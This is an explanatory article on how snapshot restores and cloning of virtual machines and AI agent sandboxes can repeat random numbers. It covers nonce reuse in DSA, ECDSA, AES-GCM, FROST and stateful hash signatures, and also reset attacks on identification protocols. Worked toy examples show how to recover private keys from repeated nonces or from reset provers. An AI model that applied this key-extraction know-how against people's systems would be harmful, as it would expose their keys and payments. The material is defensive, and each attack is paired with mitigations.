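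Some files can still cause values to repeat after a restore. Many Linux systems save a random seed to disk for the next boot. Firecracker is AWS's software for running small virtual machines (microVMs), and its *Entropy for Clones* advises operators to delete the seed file before taking a snapshot. A program may also store a nonce or a counter in a file, and an ordinary file rollback will restore the old value.

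### Computing a private key from two signatures

The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) shows why one repeated nonce is enough. Its public parameters are a large prime p, a smaller prime q that divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers repeat after q steps modulo p. The signer has a private key x and publishes y = gˣ mod p. To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a secret random nonce k and computes

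r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q,

s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q.

The signature is the pair (r, s). Here k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo q.

Suppose the signer uses the same k for a second message with hash h′. The value of r depends only on k and the public parameters, so it does not change, and an observer can spot the repetition. Multiplying both signature equations by k gives

ks = h + xr (mod q),

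ks′ = h′ + xr (mod q).

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key:

k(s − s′) = h − h′, so k = (h − h′)(s − s′)⁻¹ (mod q).

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side. With k in hand, either of the original equations yields the private key:

x = (sk − h)r⁻¹ (mod q).

To check this with small numbers, let q = 11, p = 23, g = 4 and the private key x = 7. The signer uses the nonce k = 3 for two messages with hashes 5 and 2.

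1. Since 4³ = 64 leaves 18 when divided by 23, and 18 leaves 7 when divided by 11, r = 7.
2. The inverse of 3 modulo 11 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12. The first signature value is therefore s = 4 × (5 + 7 × 7) = 216, which is 7 modulo 11.
3. The second is s′ = 4 × (2 + 7 × 7) = 204, which is 6 modulo 11.
4. The observer computes k = (5 − 2)/(7 − 6) = 3.
5. Then x = (7 × 3 − 5)/7 = 16/7. Modulo 11, 16 is 5 and the inverse of 7 is 8, so x = 5 × 8 = 40, which is 7.

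Anyone could find this toy key by trying every possibility. That is infeasible with a real key, but the calculation above still takes only a few arithmetic operations. It also works for ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA, because its signing equation has the same form.

### Browsers and web servers in 2010

Ristenpart and Yilek were the first to demonstrate such failures in widely used software. They began with browsers, which people sometimes run in a virtual machine so they can undo a malware infection by restoring a snapshot. At the time, a browser opening a TLS connection usually chose a secret and encrypted it with the website's public key. Both sides derived the connection's keys from this secret and two values that an eavesdropper could see. If a browser sent the same secret to a malicious site and to a bank, the malicious site could decrypt its copy and use it to read the traffic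 with the bank.

The researchers opened a browser, took a snapshot, and restored it before each visit to one of two websites. Firefox sent both sites the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. It stopped repeating the secret once the user's mouse movements had produced 100 events, because Firefox then added new randomness. Chrome on Linux repeated the secret if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari never sent the same secret to both sites, though they sometimes repeated it to the same site.

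The server tests used an Apache web server with a DSA key. Apache seeded its random number generator at startup and, before each connection, added the time in seconds, the process number and some memory contents. After a restore, the process number and memory contents were apparently unchanged. To make the generator repeat its output, an attacker therefore only had to connect when the server's clock showed the same second as in an earlier run.

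Ristenpart and Yilek restored the server five times in each configuration while a script tried to connect to it ten times a second. They then checked the ten pairs of runs for repeated values.

| Virtual machine software | Clock synchronisation | Host restarted before each run | Pairs with the same session identifier | Pairs with the same DSA nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | Off | No | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
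| VMware | Off | Yes | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | On | No | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | On | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| VMware | On | No | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VMware | On | Yes | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Clock synchronisation often did not help because the restored machine answered connections before correcting its clock. The ten pairs in each row come from only five restores, so the percentages are rough. But an attacker needs only one matching pair, and five of the six configurations produced at least one.

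These particular attacks no longer work against current software. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped the key exchange that exposed the browsers, and OpenSSL now mixes the private key and the message into its DSA and ECDSA nonces. The same flaw can still occur in an agent's own code or in a less carefully written library.

### Asking the kernel for a new number

Ristenpart and Yilek doubted that requesting a random number from the kernel immediately before using it would be enough to prevent repeats, since a restore also resets the kernel. Everspaugh and colleagues tested this on Linux 3.2 and found that `/dev/urandom` could repeat its output after a restore.

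That version of Linux collected unpredictable events in one pool and generated random numbers from another. It moved new data from the first pool to the second only under certain conditions, so a number could repeat in three ways.

1. The output pool still had credit from before the snapshot. Linux could then answer a request for up to 7 bytes without adding anything new.
2. New events had reached a small buffer but not the main pool. Linux emptied the buffer after 64 interrupts (signals from devices) or when an interrupt arrived after a second had passed, and output could repeat until then.
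3. Linux estimated that the main pool held less than 192 bits of randomness. It then moved nothing across, and output could repeat without limit until the estimate rose.

In tests of the buffer delay on Xen, seven of eight snapshots gave at least one repeated 512-bit output, and the longest run of repeats lasted 1.7 seconds after the restore. No repeats appeared in 20 snapshots on VMware. Draining the main pool before taking the snapshot caused every snapshot on both systems to give repeated output for the full 30 seconds of the test. A program without special privileges could keep the pool drained, and the repeats then lasted for the full two minutes of a longer test.

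Everspaugh and colleagues also had OpenSSL generate a new RSA key immediately after each restore. An RSA private key consists of two secret primes, whose product is public. Of 27 snapshots, each restored twice, one produced two keys that shared a prime. This breaks both keys, because a computer can quickly find the shared prime p as the greatest common divisor of the public numbers N₁ = p × a and N₂ = p × b. When the researchers switched off a Linux feature that places programs at random memory addresses, 23 of 30 snapshots produced identical private keys across restores. OpenSSL had been using leftover memory contents as extra seed material, and the random addresses had supplied most of the variation.

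Other systems had the same weakness. FreeBSD repeated output for up to 100 seconds. On Windows 7, two of the standard interfaces gave identical sequences after every restore for the full half hour of the test.

Someone who steals a snapshot learns the generator's state at the moment it was taken, and may be able to predict later outputs even if none repeat. Everspaugh and colleagues estimated how many guesses this would take for a machine on Xen after a restore. The first output required none, the second about 2²⁰ and the tenth about 2²⁷, all within reach of an ordinary computer. These are lower bounds under assumptions that favour the attacker.

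### Generation identifiers

A restored virtual machine's own memory doesn't show that it has been restored, but the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine, can provide this information. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a generation identifier, a random 128-bit value in memory that the hypervisor shares with the machine. The value changes when someone restores a snapshot or backup, or clones the machine. It stays the same through a reboot, a pause, or a live migration to another host, since none of these returns the machine to an earlier state.

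Windows 10 already used such an identifier on Microsoft's Hyper-V. In 2022 Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's random number generator, proposed the same for Linux, which added it in version 5.18. When the identifier changes, Linux mixes the new value into its generator and reseeds. Firecracker added the device in version 1.8.0 for machines with Intel-type processors. Machines that describe their hardware through a DeviceTree, as many ARM systems do, need Linux 6.10 or later, according to *random for clones*, a mirrored copy of Firecracker documentation from 2024.

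The new identifier takes effect in several steps:

1. The hypervisor loads the snapshot, writes a new identifier and sends the machine a notification.
2. The machine resumes, and its kernel reseeds when it processes the notification.
3. The kernel notifies applications.
4. Each application that listens for the notification reseeds its own generator.

A program that requests a number between the first two steps may get one that the machine has already used. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) calls the mechanism "slightly racy" for this reason. The delay is longer for applications. Donenfeld's original patches deliberately did not notify them, and Linux has done so only since version 6.8. A library may still miss the notification, because it runs only when a program calls it and has no loop of its own in which to wait for messages.

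A counter suits libraries better, because a library can compare it with the last value it read each time it needs a random number. In NetBSD, another Unix-like system, a change of identifier advances a system value that applications can check, according to *acpivmgenid(4)*. The Linux kernel (2026) gained a generation counter in a device called VMClock, which originally helped virtual machines detect disrupted clocks. The hypervisor increases the counter when it loads a snapshot but not during a live migration, and applications can also wait for a notification. Firecracker supports the device.

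AWS's current instructions still leave much of this work to developers. *Working with snapshots* covers Lambda MicroVMs, a service that starts many Firecracker machines from one snapshot of a running application. It says that software reading `/dev/urandom` keeps its randomness across clones, but that developers using OpenSSL have to use a version that AWS has patched. Developers also have to create identifiers and secrets after a machine starts, or replace the old ones in a function that runs at startup.

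E2B's sandboxes also run on Firecracker. Their kernels may reseed after a restore, depending on the versions of Firecracker and Linux in use, and their applications may too, depending on the code in the sandbox. An operator can check by drawing a few numbers from a program's random number library, taking a snapshot, starting two clones and comparing the next numbers they draw. Identical numbers prove there is a fault, but different numbers are weaker evidence that there isn't one, since a small difference in timing might have caused them.

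Repeated identifiers can cause problems even when no key is at stake. Python's `random` module, which isn't meant for secrets, keeps its state in the program's memory, so two clones could generate the same payment reference and attach it to different invoices. The bank would then treat the second payment as a duplicate, return the confirmation for the first, and never pay the second invoice.

A virtual machine's generation identifier doesn't change when someone saves and restores a single process inside the machine, even though the process's library's random number generator returns to its old state. A new identifier also can't replace a number that a program drew before the snapshot. If the invoice agent picks its nonce just before the 10:01 checkpoint and signs just after, every branch from that checkpoint will use the same nonce, even if the kernel reseeds immediately.

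### Hedged randomness

Ristenpart and Yilek's remedy deals with the nonce at the point of use. Instead of using the generator's output R directly, the software computes

nonce material = HMAC(R, operation, private key, message, counter).

HMAC is a standard keyed hash function, and here R is its key. The software increases the counter if it needs more than one block of output. If R is new, the output is as good as ordinary randomness. If a restore repeats R but the agent signs a different message, the output still changes, so the subtraction that exposed the DSA key no longer works. If both R and the message repeat, the agent produces the same signature again, so an observer learns nothing new about the key.

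For signatures, Ristenpart and Yilek prove the stronger result that even an attacker who chooses R for every signature is at most about twice as likely to forge one as a comparable attacker against the original scheme with perfect randomness. The proof treats the hash function as ideal, a common assumption in cryptography. For encryption, a repeated R can still reveal that two messages are identical.

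Hedging needs no change at the receiving end, since a hedged signature looks like any other. Hedging added 8% to the time for a DSA signature with a 1,024-bit key and 3% with a 2,048-bit key. The largest slowdown was 32%, for one form of RSA encryption with short keys. Hedging made no discernible difference to the time to open a complete TLS connection.

Generating a new key is harder to protect, because there is usually no existing key or message to mix in. Two clones that each generate a key from the same R will get the same key. Mixing in the virtual machine's generation identifier would give them different keys, provided that the program reads the new value. Hedging also does not protect some protocols in which an agent proves its identity, because they fix the random value before the challenge arrives.

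### Deterministic signatures and hardware faults

A signer can also do without random numbers. RFC 6979, published in 2013, derives the nonce for DSA and ECDSA from the private key and the hash of the message, so a restore has no effect on it. Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, does the same by design. In its 2023 signature standard, the US standards agency NIST approved both Ed25519 and deterministic ECDSA, and stopped approving DSA for new signatures.

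The drawback is that signing the same message twice always uses the same nonce. This is harmless when the computer works correctly, but an attacker who can cause a calculation error may learn the key. In simplified form, Ed25519 computes

S = k + ca,

where a is the private key, k is the nonce, and c is a hash of the message, the public key and a public value R that the signer computes from k. Suppose the attacker gets two signatures on one message and causes an error in R during the second. The signer hashes the wrong R and gets a different c′, but k has not changed. The attacker can compute both hashes from the published signatures, and

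S − S′ = (c − c′)a

reveals a.

An attacker might cause such an error by disturbing a chip's power supply or flipping bits in its memory. This is a realistic worry for a device the attacker physically holds, but less so for an agent in a data centre. A signer can detect many errors by checking its own signature before releasing it.

Hedging makes the attack harder because k changes even when the message does not. ML-DSA, a 2024 NIST signature standard meant to resist quantum computers, uses hedging by default and offers a deterministic version as an option. But an attacker who can both restore the machine and cause errors may defeat hedging too. If the restore makes the generator repeat R and the agent signs the same message again, k is the same as before.

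### Encryption that tolerates a repeated nonce

Encryption also depends on nonces, and many programs get them by counting. AES-GCM, the most common method for encrypting network traffic, requires a different nonce for every message under one key. From the key and nonce it produces a keystream, a string of random-looking bits K, and adds it to the message P bit by bit:

C = P ⊕ K.

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a second message P′ uses the same nonce, then

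C ⊕ C′ = (P ⊕ K) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ K) = P ⊕ P′.

XORing two ciphertexts encrypted with the same key and nonce cancels the keystream, so an eavesdropper who knows one message can read the other as far as the two overlap. If an agent sends forms with mostly predictable text, partial knowledge may be enough to recover the amounts and account numbers. AES-GCM also protects each message with a tag that reveals tampering. Two messages with the same nonce give an equation for the secret value behind the tags, and an attacker who solves it can alter later messages without detection.

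Two clones can encrypt different messages with the same key and nonce even if their random number generators work correctly. TLS 1.3 forms its nonces from a fixed secret and a message counter, both held in the program's memory. If an operator clones a machine with an open connection, both copies have the same key and next counter value. The server will probably reject the second copy's message, but an eavesdropper could capture both. AWS advises developers to check connections after a restore and reopen them where necessary. A sandbox that drops its connections, as E2B's do, avoids the problem for those connections, but not for a counter that the agent itself keeps for encrypting files.

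AES-GCM-SIV, specified in RFC 8452 in 2019, limits the damage from a repeated nonce, a property cryptographers call misuse resistance. It computes a tag from the key, the nonce and the entire message, then uses that tag as the starting point for the keystream. Two different messages with the same nonce will almost certainly get different tags, and therefore different keystreams. Two identical messages with the same nonce produce identical ciphertexts, so an eavesdropper learns only that the messages are equal.

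AES-GCM-SIV requires the sender to read the whole message before encrypting any of it, which makes it awkward for long streams. Both ends also have to support it, whereas a hedged nonce works with existing recipients. AES-GCM-SIV also does not detect replay, so a restored agent can resend an old message that is still valid.

### Threshold signing with stored nonces

Deriving nonces from the message does not work for every kind of signature. In a threshold scheme, several parties hold shares of a private key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. A company could require its invoice agent and a separate approval server to sign every payment together, so that a copy of the agent's share alone would not be enough to authorize a payment.

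FROST, specified in RFC 9591 in 2024, does this in two rounds. In the first, each signer draws two secret nonces, d and e, and publishes values computed from them, called commitments. In the second, each signer receives the message and everybody's commitments, and returns

z = d + ρe + λcs (mod q),

where s is the signer's key share and λ is a public number that depends on who is taking part. The numbers ρ and c are hashes that depend on the message and everyone's commitments.

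Signers can complete the first round in advance and store the nonces, which makes later signing faster. Restoring a snapshot that contains those nonces makes spent ones available again. Each answer with the same d and e gives an attacker one equation with three unknowns: d, e and s. Three answers with different values of ρ and c are normally enough to solve for the key share s. An attacker who already holds the other required shares can then sign alone.

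Deterministic nonces would make the problem worse. With a single signer, the same message produces the same nonce and the same equation, so repetition reveals nothing. In FROST, ρ and c also depend on the other parties' commitments. A dishonest co-signer could request three signatures on one message and send new commitments each time. A signer that derived d and e from the message would reuse them with different values of ρ and c, which would let the co-signer compute the signer's share without any restore.

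FROST mixes the key share into its nonces as a precaution against a weak random number generator. This doesn't protect against a restore, because the signer makes its nonces before it knows the message or the other signers' commitments, so the nonces repeat if the generator's output does.

Deleting each nonce pair before releasing the answer protects against an ordinary crash but not against restoring an older snapshot, which still contains the pair. A restored signer has to discard all stored nonces, abandon any signature in progress and start again with new randomness. A signal that the restore has happened must therefore reach the signer before it answers anyone.

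### Signature keys that count their uses

Stateful hash-based signature schemes must never reuse a position in a list of keys. Their security rests only on hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers. NIST approved two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, in SP 800-208 in 2020. Both combine many one-time keys under a single public key. The signer keeps an index of the next unused key and increases it with every signature.

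An older and simpler one-time scheme by Leslie Lamport shows why each key can safely sign only one message. For each bit of the message's hash, the private key contains two secret numbers, one for 0 and one for 1. The public key contains the hashes of these numbers. To sign, the owner reveals the secret number that matches each bit. Suppose a restored agent uses the same key to sign two messages whose four-bit hashes are 0011 and 0101. Together, the two signatures reveal both secrets for the second and third bits. An attacker can then sign any message whose hash is 0001 or 0111.

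Real hashes are much longer, and LMS and XMSS use chains of hashes instead of pairs of secrets. SP 800-208 still warns that two signatures from the same one-time key make it feasible to forge others. A key can be reused without any random number repeating, so neither hedging nor reseeding helps.

These schemes are also vulnerable to checkpoints that save only files. If the invoice agent kept such a key and its index in the project folder, restoring the folder in Cline would set the index back. The next signature would reuse a one-time key, even though the machine's memory and random number generator were unaffected. Cloning the folder would also lead to key reuse, because both copies would start from the same index.

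SP 800-208 therefore requires signers to keep these keys in a hardware module that does not release them. The module must also record a one-time key as used before it outputs the signature. If the power fails between those two steps, the module wastes a key but does not use it twice. Organisations that need several signers can give each module its own set of one-time keys under a common public key. Agents could also each receive a separate set before they start, but cloning an agent would again leave two signers using the same set.

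An agent that runs in a restorable machine and holds its own key is better off with a stateless signature scheme. Neither ML-DSA nor SLH-DSA keeps an index that a restore could roll back. SLH-DSA, the hash-based scheme that NIST standardised in 2024, selects from so many keys that it doesn't have to record which ones it has used. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519.

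## Proving identity when the prover can be rewound

In an identification protocol, a prover, such as the invoice agent, convinces a verifier, such as a bank, that it holds a private key. A challenge-response login is one example. In some other identification protocols, the prover picks a random number before it sees the challenge, so hedging cannot mix the challenge into that number. An attacker who can restore the prover and send it a second challenge may then be able to compute the private key.

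*Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) describes this attack and four ways to prevent it. Its main example is a smartcard whose secure hardware stops a thief from reading the key. The thief can still cut the card's power, which returns it to its initial state, and run it again with the same random numbers. Forcing a device to crash and resume from an older state has the same effect. *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) names virtual machines as another realistic target.

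### Extracting a key with two challenges

The paper's example is an older protocol based on square roots. The public key is a pair of numbers, N and u, where N is the product of two secret primes. The private key s is a square root of u modulo N, which means that s² leaves the remainder u when divided by N. Finding such a root is as hard as factoring N, which is infeasible if the primes are large enough. One round of the protocol has four steps.

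1. The prover picks a random number r and sends y = r² mod N.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, which is either 0 or 1.
3. The prover returns a = r if c = 0, or a = rs mod N if c = 1.
4. The verifier accepts if a² = y × uᶜ (mod N).

For a small example, let N = 77, s = 10 and u = 23, since 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. If the prover picks r = 5, it sends y = 25. It answers challenge 0 with 5, and the verifier checks that 5² = 25. It answers challenge 1 with 5 × 10 = 50, and the verifier checks that 50² = 2,500 and 25 × 23 = 575 both leave a remainder of 36 when divided by 77.

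An impostor without s can prepare for one challenge but not both. To prepare for challenge 1, the impostor could choose the answer 4 first and work backwards to y = 71, because 71 × 23 and 4² both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by the modulus. If the verifier sends 0 instead, the impostor needs a square root of 71 and doesn't know one. The verifier therefore catches an impostor half the time in each round, and 20 rounds reduce the impostor's chance of success to about one in a million.

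The same trick shows why an ordinary run doesn't reveal the key. Anyone can make up a convincing record of a round, such as "71, 1, 4", by choosing the challenge and answer first, so such a record cannot reveal s.

A restore lets the attacker collect both answers for the same y:

1. The attacker, posing as a verifier, receives y = 25, sends challenge 0 and gets 5.
2. The attacker restores the prover to the moment just after it sent y.
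3. The attacker sends challenge 1 and gets 50.
4. Dividing the second answer by the first gives rs/r = s. Modulo 77, the inverse of 5 is 31, because 5 × 31 = 155 leaves 1. The result is 50 × 31 = 1,550, which leaves 10.

Suppose the invoice agent uses this protocol to identify itself to a receipt service run by a dishonest supplier. The service sends challenge 0, records the answer and then returns a malformed receipt that crashes the agent. The platform restores the agent's sandbox from a memory snapshot taken before the login. If the random number generator repeats its output, the agent sends the same y again, and the service sends challenge 1. The supplier can now compute the agent's private key from the two answers, without access to the snapshot or the restore function. A checkpoint that saves only the conversation would not expose the key in this way, because the agent would pick a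 new r.

### Why proofs of knowledge fail under resets

The square-root protocol is a proof of knowledge: it convinces the verifier that the prover knows a secret, not merely that the secret exists. Cryptographers say that a prover knows a secret if an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, can obtain the secret by running the prover, resetting it and running it again. In the example, the extractor gets both answers this way and divides one by the other to find the secret.

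An attacker who can reset the prover can also run the extractor. Bellare and colleagues conclude that every identification protocol based on a proof of knowledge in this sense is open to a reset attack, because the definition requires an extractor. Most of the efficient smartcard protocols of the time were of this kind. Increasing N or the number of rounds does not prevent the attack.

Okamoto-Schnorr, another protocol of this kind, has two private numbers x₁ and x₂. The prover picks r₁ and r₂, sends a value computed from them, and answers a challenge c with

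yᵢ = rᵢ + cxᵢ (mod q), for i = 1 and 2.

If an attacker gets answers yᵢ and yᵢ′ to two challenges c and c′ with the same r₁ and r₂, subtraction gives

xᵢ = (yᵢ − yᵢ′)(c − c′)⁻¹ (mod q).

This is the same kind of calculation that recovers a signing key from a repeated nonce.

The general result applies to the usual extractor, which treats the prover as a black box and sees only its messages. Bitansky and Paneth note that a proof of knowledge can withstand resets if its extractor must also read the prover's program. An attacker who can only restart the prover does not have that program. Such protocols exist, but they are complicated constructions from theoretical cryptography, and an agent has simpler ways to log in.

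### Resets before and during an impersonation

Proving that a protocol is safe requires stating what the attacker can do. Bellare and colleagues define two settings, CR1 and CR2, where CR stands for "concurrent reset".

In CR1, the attacker first interacts with the prover and later tries to impersonate it. The definition takes the form of a game:

1. The game generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
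2. The attacker can start any number of prover instances. Each gets its own random numbers, which stay fixed.
3. The attacker can give any instance any valid beginning of a conversation and receive the prover's next message. Asking an instance to continue from several different beginnings is equivalent to resetting it.
4. Once the attacker contacts the verifier, the provers stop answering.
5. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts. A protocol is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

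This game also covers clones. Two clones that start with the same random numbers and receive different challenges give the attacker the same answers as one agent restored between challenges. *Resettably Secure Computation*, by Goyal and Sahai, explains how an attacker can also interleave several conversations with a single resettable device. The attacker abandons one conversation, resets the device to hold another, and later returns to the first by repeating its earlier messages exactly.

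In CR2, the attacker can keep using and resetting the prover while talking to the verifier. This makes a successful attack harder to define, because the attacker can relay messages between the two. For example, the attacker can forward a bank's challenge to the agent and send the agent's correct answer back to the bank. *Unconditionally-secure and reusable public-key authentication* (2011) observes that no identification protocol prevents this, although the verifier can still be sure that the real prover was active at the time.

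The definition does not count relaying messages between the prover and the verifier as a win for the attacker, because no protocol would be secure if it did. To exclude relaying, Bellare and colleagues give each completed run a session identifier, which the prover generates and the verifier accepts. Roughly, if the prover and the verifier finish with matching identifiers, the run counts as the prover's own login, whoever carried the messages. To win, an attacker has to get the verifier to accept a run that the prover did not take part in.

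That definition of impersonation is sensible, but it leaves an agent's owner exposed to relay attacks. A malicious tool could ask the invoice agent to identify itself, open its own connection to the bank, and relay the bank's challenge to the agent and the agent's response back. The tool would then control the connection, even though the agent took part in the login. This attack works without restoring the agent to an earlier state. To prevent it, the agent and the bank must check that they are on the same connection.

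### Signing or decrypting a challenge

The simplest protocol that is secure in CR1 is the ordinary challenge-response login with a long random challenge. The signature scheme must be deterministic and stateless, meaning that signing uses no random numbers and changes no stored data. Restoring such a signer gains the attacker nothing, because its answers depend only on the key and the challenge, and the attacker could get the same answers by querying it repeatedly without a restore.

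Ordinary security proofs for signatures assume that the signer uses new random numbers for every message, so they don't cover a signer that can be reset. An attacker who resets the signer can make it sign different messages with the same random numbers. A signer that counts its uses has a similar problem, since restoring it sets the counter back.

For a deterministic, stateless scheme, Bellare and colleagues prove that

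Pr[impersonation] ≤ Pr[forgery] + q/2ᵛ,

where v is the length of the challenge in bits and q is the number of messages the attacker obtained from the prover. Pr[forgery] is the success probability of a forger who takes about as long as the attacker and sees at most q signatures.

The second term is the chance of a lucky repeat. An attacker with q signatures can answer the verifier if its challenge happens to be one that the prover has already signed. Otherwise the attacker needs a signature on a new message, which is a forgery. If the attacker collected a billion signatures and the challenge had 128 bits, the chance of a repeat would be

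10⁹/2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

Collecting a billion signatures at one per second would take about 32 years. With a 32-bit challenge, a million signatures would give the attacker about a 1 in 4,300 chance at each login. This weakness comes from the short challenge and would exist even if the agent were never restored.

Signature schemes of this kind exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. That is about the weakest assumption in cryptography, and nearly everything else in the field depends on it. For CR2, Bellare and colleagues modify the protocol so that the prover also sends a challenge.

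The prover can instead demonstrate that it can decrypt. The verifier encrypts a random challenge with the prover's public key, and the prover returns the decrypted value. Decryption is deterministic, so resets again gain the attacker nothing. But the prover decrypts whatever a supposed verifier sends, so the encryption scheme must remain secure against an attacker who can have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. If it does, then

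Pr[impersonation] ≤ Adv[encryption] + (2q + 2)/2ᵛ,

where Adv[encryption] measures how well an attacker with this ability can break the encryption. With the same billion queries and 128-bit challenge, the last term is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. As with signatures, the CR2 version needs extra steps.

Both protocols let a stranger choose the input to a private-key operation, so the agent should not use that key for anything else. If the invoice agent signed arbitrary challenges with the key it uses to sign payment orders, a dishonest verifier could send the text of a payment order as its challenge and receive a valid signature on it. Similarly, if the agent identified itself with the key that decrypts its confidential mail, the verifier could send an intercepted message for the agent to decrypt. The usual precaution is to have a separate key for logging in, or to add a fixed label to every challenge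 before signing it.

### Making the verifier commit first

The third construction repairs existing proofs of knowledge, such as the square-root protocol and Okamoto-Schnorr. It relies on a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender fixes a value without revealing it and later opens the envelope, but cannot change the value in between. The repaired protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier chooses its challenge and sends a commitment to it.
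2. The prover computes its random numbers from a secret key κ and the commitment, using a pseudorandom function. To anyone without κ, the outputs of such a function look random and unrelated to one another.
3. The prover uses these numbers to compute its first message, such as y, and sends it.
4. The verifier opens the commitment to reveal the challenge.
5. The prover checks the opening and answers the challenge. If the check fails, it refuses.

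This defeats the attack on the square-root protocol no matter where the attacker resets the prover to. If the attacker resets the prover to just after it sent y, the attacker can only send the original challenge, having already committed to it. If the attacker resets the prover to the beginning and commits to a different challenge, the prover computes a different r and sends a different y. The attacker then gets 5 from one run and an unrelated number times 10 from the other, and dividing one by the other no longer reveals the key.

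The method resembles hedging, with the commitment standing in for the challenge that the prover does not yet know. Its bound has three terms:

Pr[impersonation] ≤ q × Adv[PRF] + Adv[commitment] + Pr[impersonation without resets].

The first two measure how well an attacker can distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one and how well an attacker can break the commitment scheme. The last is the attacker's chance of breaking the original protocol when nobody resets the prover. The repair therefore works only if the original protocol is already secure against an attacker who runs many sessions at once. Bellare and Palacio later proved that Guillou-Quisquater, an efficient protocol related to RSA, meets this requirement under a stronger assumption than the usual one about RSA.

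The proof needs a special commitment with a trapdoor, a secret that allows its holder to open one envelope to any value. One version commits to c using a random number R and two public values g and h = gᶻ, where z is the trapdoor:

commitment = gᶜhᴿ = gᶜ⁺ᶻᴿ.

Someone who knows z can switch to another challenge c′ by choosing R′ so that c′ + zR′ = c + zR. Only the mathematical proof uses this ability. In practice, a verifier who learned z could open one commitment to two challenges and carry out the original attack, so whoever creates the keys should delete z. This construction also takes five messages, while signing a challenge takes three. An agent that can use ordinary signatures has little reason to choose it.

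### Proving that a secret exists

The last construction replaces proofs of knowledge with a proof that the prover's public key belongs to a set whose members are hard to recognise without extra information. Modulo 77, for example, 23 has a square root and 6 does not. For a large modulus N, nobody knows an efficient way to tell such numbers apart without the factors of N. An agent's public key could be a number that has a square root modulo N, and the agent would log in by proving that the root exists.

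The proof must be resettable zero-knowledge, an idea that Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced in 2000. A proof is zero-knowledge if a program without the secret, called a simulator, can produce conversations that look just like real ones to the verifier. The made-up record "71, 1, 4" is a simple example of such a conversation. A resettable zero-knowledge proof keeps this property even when the verifier can repeatedly restart the prover with the same random numbers.

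Bellare and colleagues use an argument by contradiction to outline why proving a fact about a public number can identify the prover.

1. Suppose an impostor could reset the prover, learn something, and then pass as the prover with a reasonable chance of success.
2. Take a number x, without knowing whether it belongs to the set. Let the simulator play the prover with x as its public key, and let the impostor attack it.
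3. If x belongs to the set, the simulated conversations look real, so the impostor goes on to succeed as often as against a real prover.
4. If x does not belong to the set, the statement "x belongs to the set" is false. Nobody can convince the verifier of a false statement, so the impostor fails.
5. Watching whether the impostor succeeds would therefore show whether x belongs to the set. That contradicts the assumption that this is hard to tell.

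This protocol takes a fixed number of rounds but requires the verifier to have a public key too. Bellare and colleagues think identification usually doesn't need zero-knowledge.

Later work made resettable proofs more practical, though still not simple. *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP* reduces the number of rounds for verifiers without public keys from a power of the security parameter k, which sets the key length, to roughly (log k)². *Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge In The Public-Key Model* (Micali and Reyzin, 2001) needs only three rounds, but the verifier must not use its public key more than a fixed number of times. Restoring the verifier's machine to an earlier state could make it lose count of those uses.

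### When the verifier is restored

Agents also check the identity of others. The invoice agent might ask a supplier's agent to sign a challenge before accepting new bank details. If someone restores the invoice agent from a checkpoint and its random number generator repeats its earlier output, the agent will send the same challenge again. An attacker who recorded the supplier's earlier answer can then replay it, and the signature will be valid.

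The CR1 game excludes this attack because it forbids resetting the verifier, which Bellare and colleagues saw no practical need to consider in 2001. They add that the signing and decryption protocols would remain secure even if the attacker could reset the verifier. But in CR1 the attacker loses access to the prover before contacting the verifier, so the prover never answers one of the verifier's challenges in advance, as it does in the replay attack. A restored agent therefore needs new randomness before it sends a challenge, even if its own signatures are deterministic.

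Restoring the verifier also breaks the square-root protocol. An impostor sends any y and sees that the challenge is 0. After a restore, the verifier sends 0 again, so the impostor can send a new y prepared for that challenge. Cryptographers have protected verifiers by making each challenge a pseudorandom function of the messages received so far, so that a different y leads to an unrelated challenge. This helps only if challenges are too long to guess, and it does not stop replay, because an attacker who repeats the recorded messages will get the recorded challenge.

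Zero-knowledge proofs face a limit like the one for proofs of knowledge when the verifier must be protected against resets. Many simulators work by resetting the verifier until it sends a challenge they have prepared for. Bitansky and Paneth explain that a dishonest prover who can reset the verifier could do the same and "prove" false statements. A protocol that resists such provers therefore needs a simulator that reads the verifier's program. Barak, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Lindell built the first such protocol in 2001.

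When two agents verify each other's identity, both may be restorable from checkpoints. *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions* (Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2013) gives zero-knowledge protocols that remain secure when either side is reset, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The number of rounds grows with the security parameter, so the result matters more as proof that such protocols are possible than as a design for agents. Chung and colleagues also point out that a stateless protocol that is secure when run many times is automatically secure against resets. This applies to signing a challenge with a deterministic signature scheme.

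### What deterministic signing does for an agent

An agent can therefore log in with an ordinary signature scheme. Signing a fresh 128-bit challenge with Ed25519 or deterministic ECDSA meets the requirements of the CR1 theorem. A hedged signature should also work, because Ristenpart and Yilek's proof allows the attacker to choose the random input. Neither option requires a new protocol or a change to the bank's software if the bank already accepts such signatures.

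This protects the key from an attacker who can trigger restores but cannot read the agent's state, such as a dishonest tool or a customer who can rewind a hosted agent but cannot access its files. The attacker can obtain signatures on any number of challenges but still cannot answer a new one without the agent.

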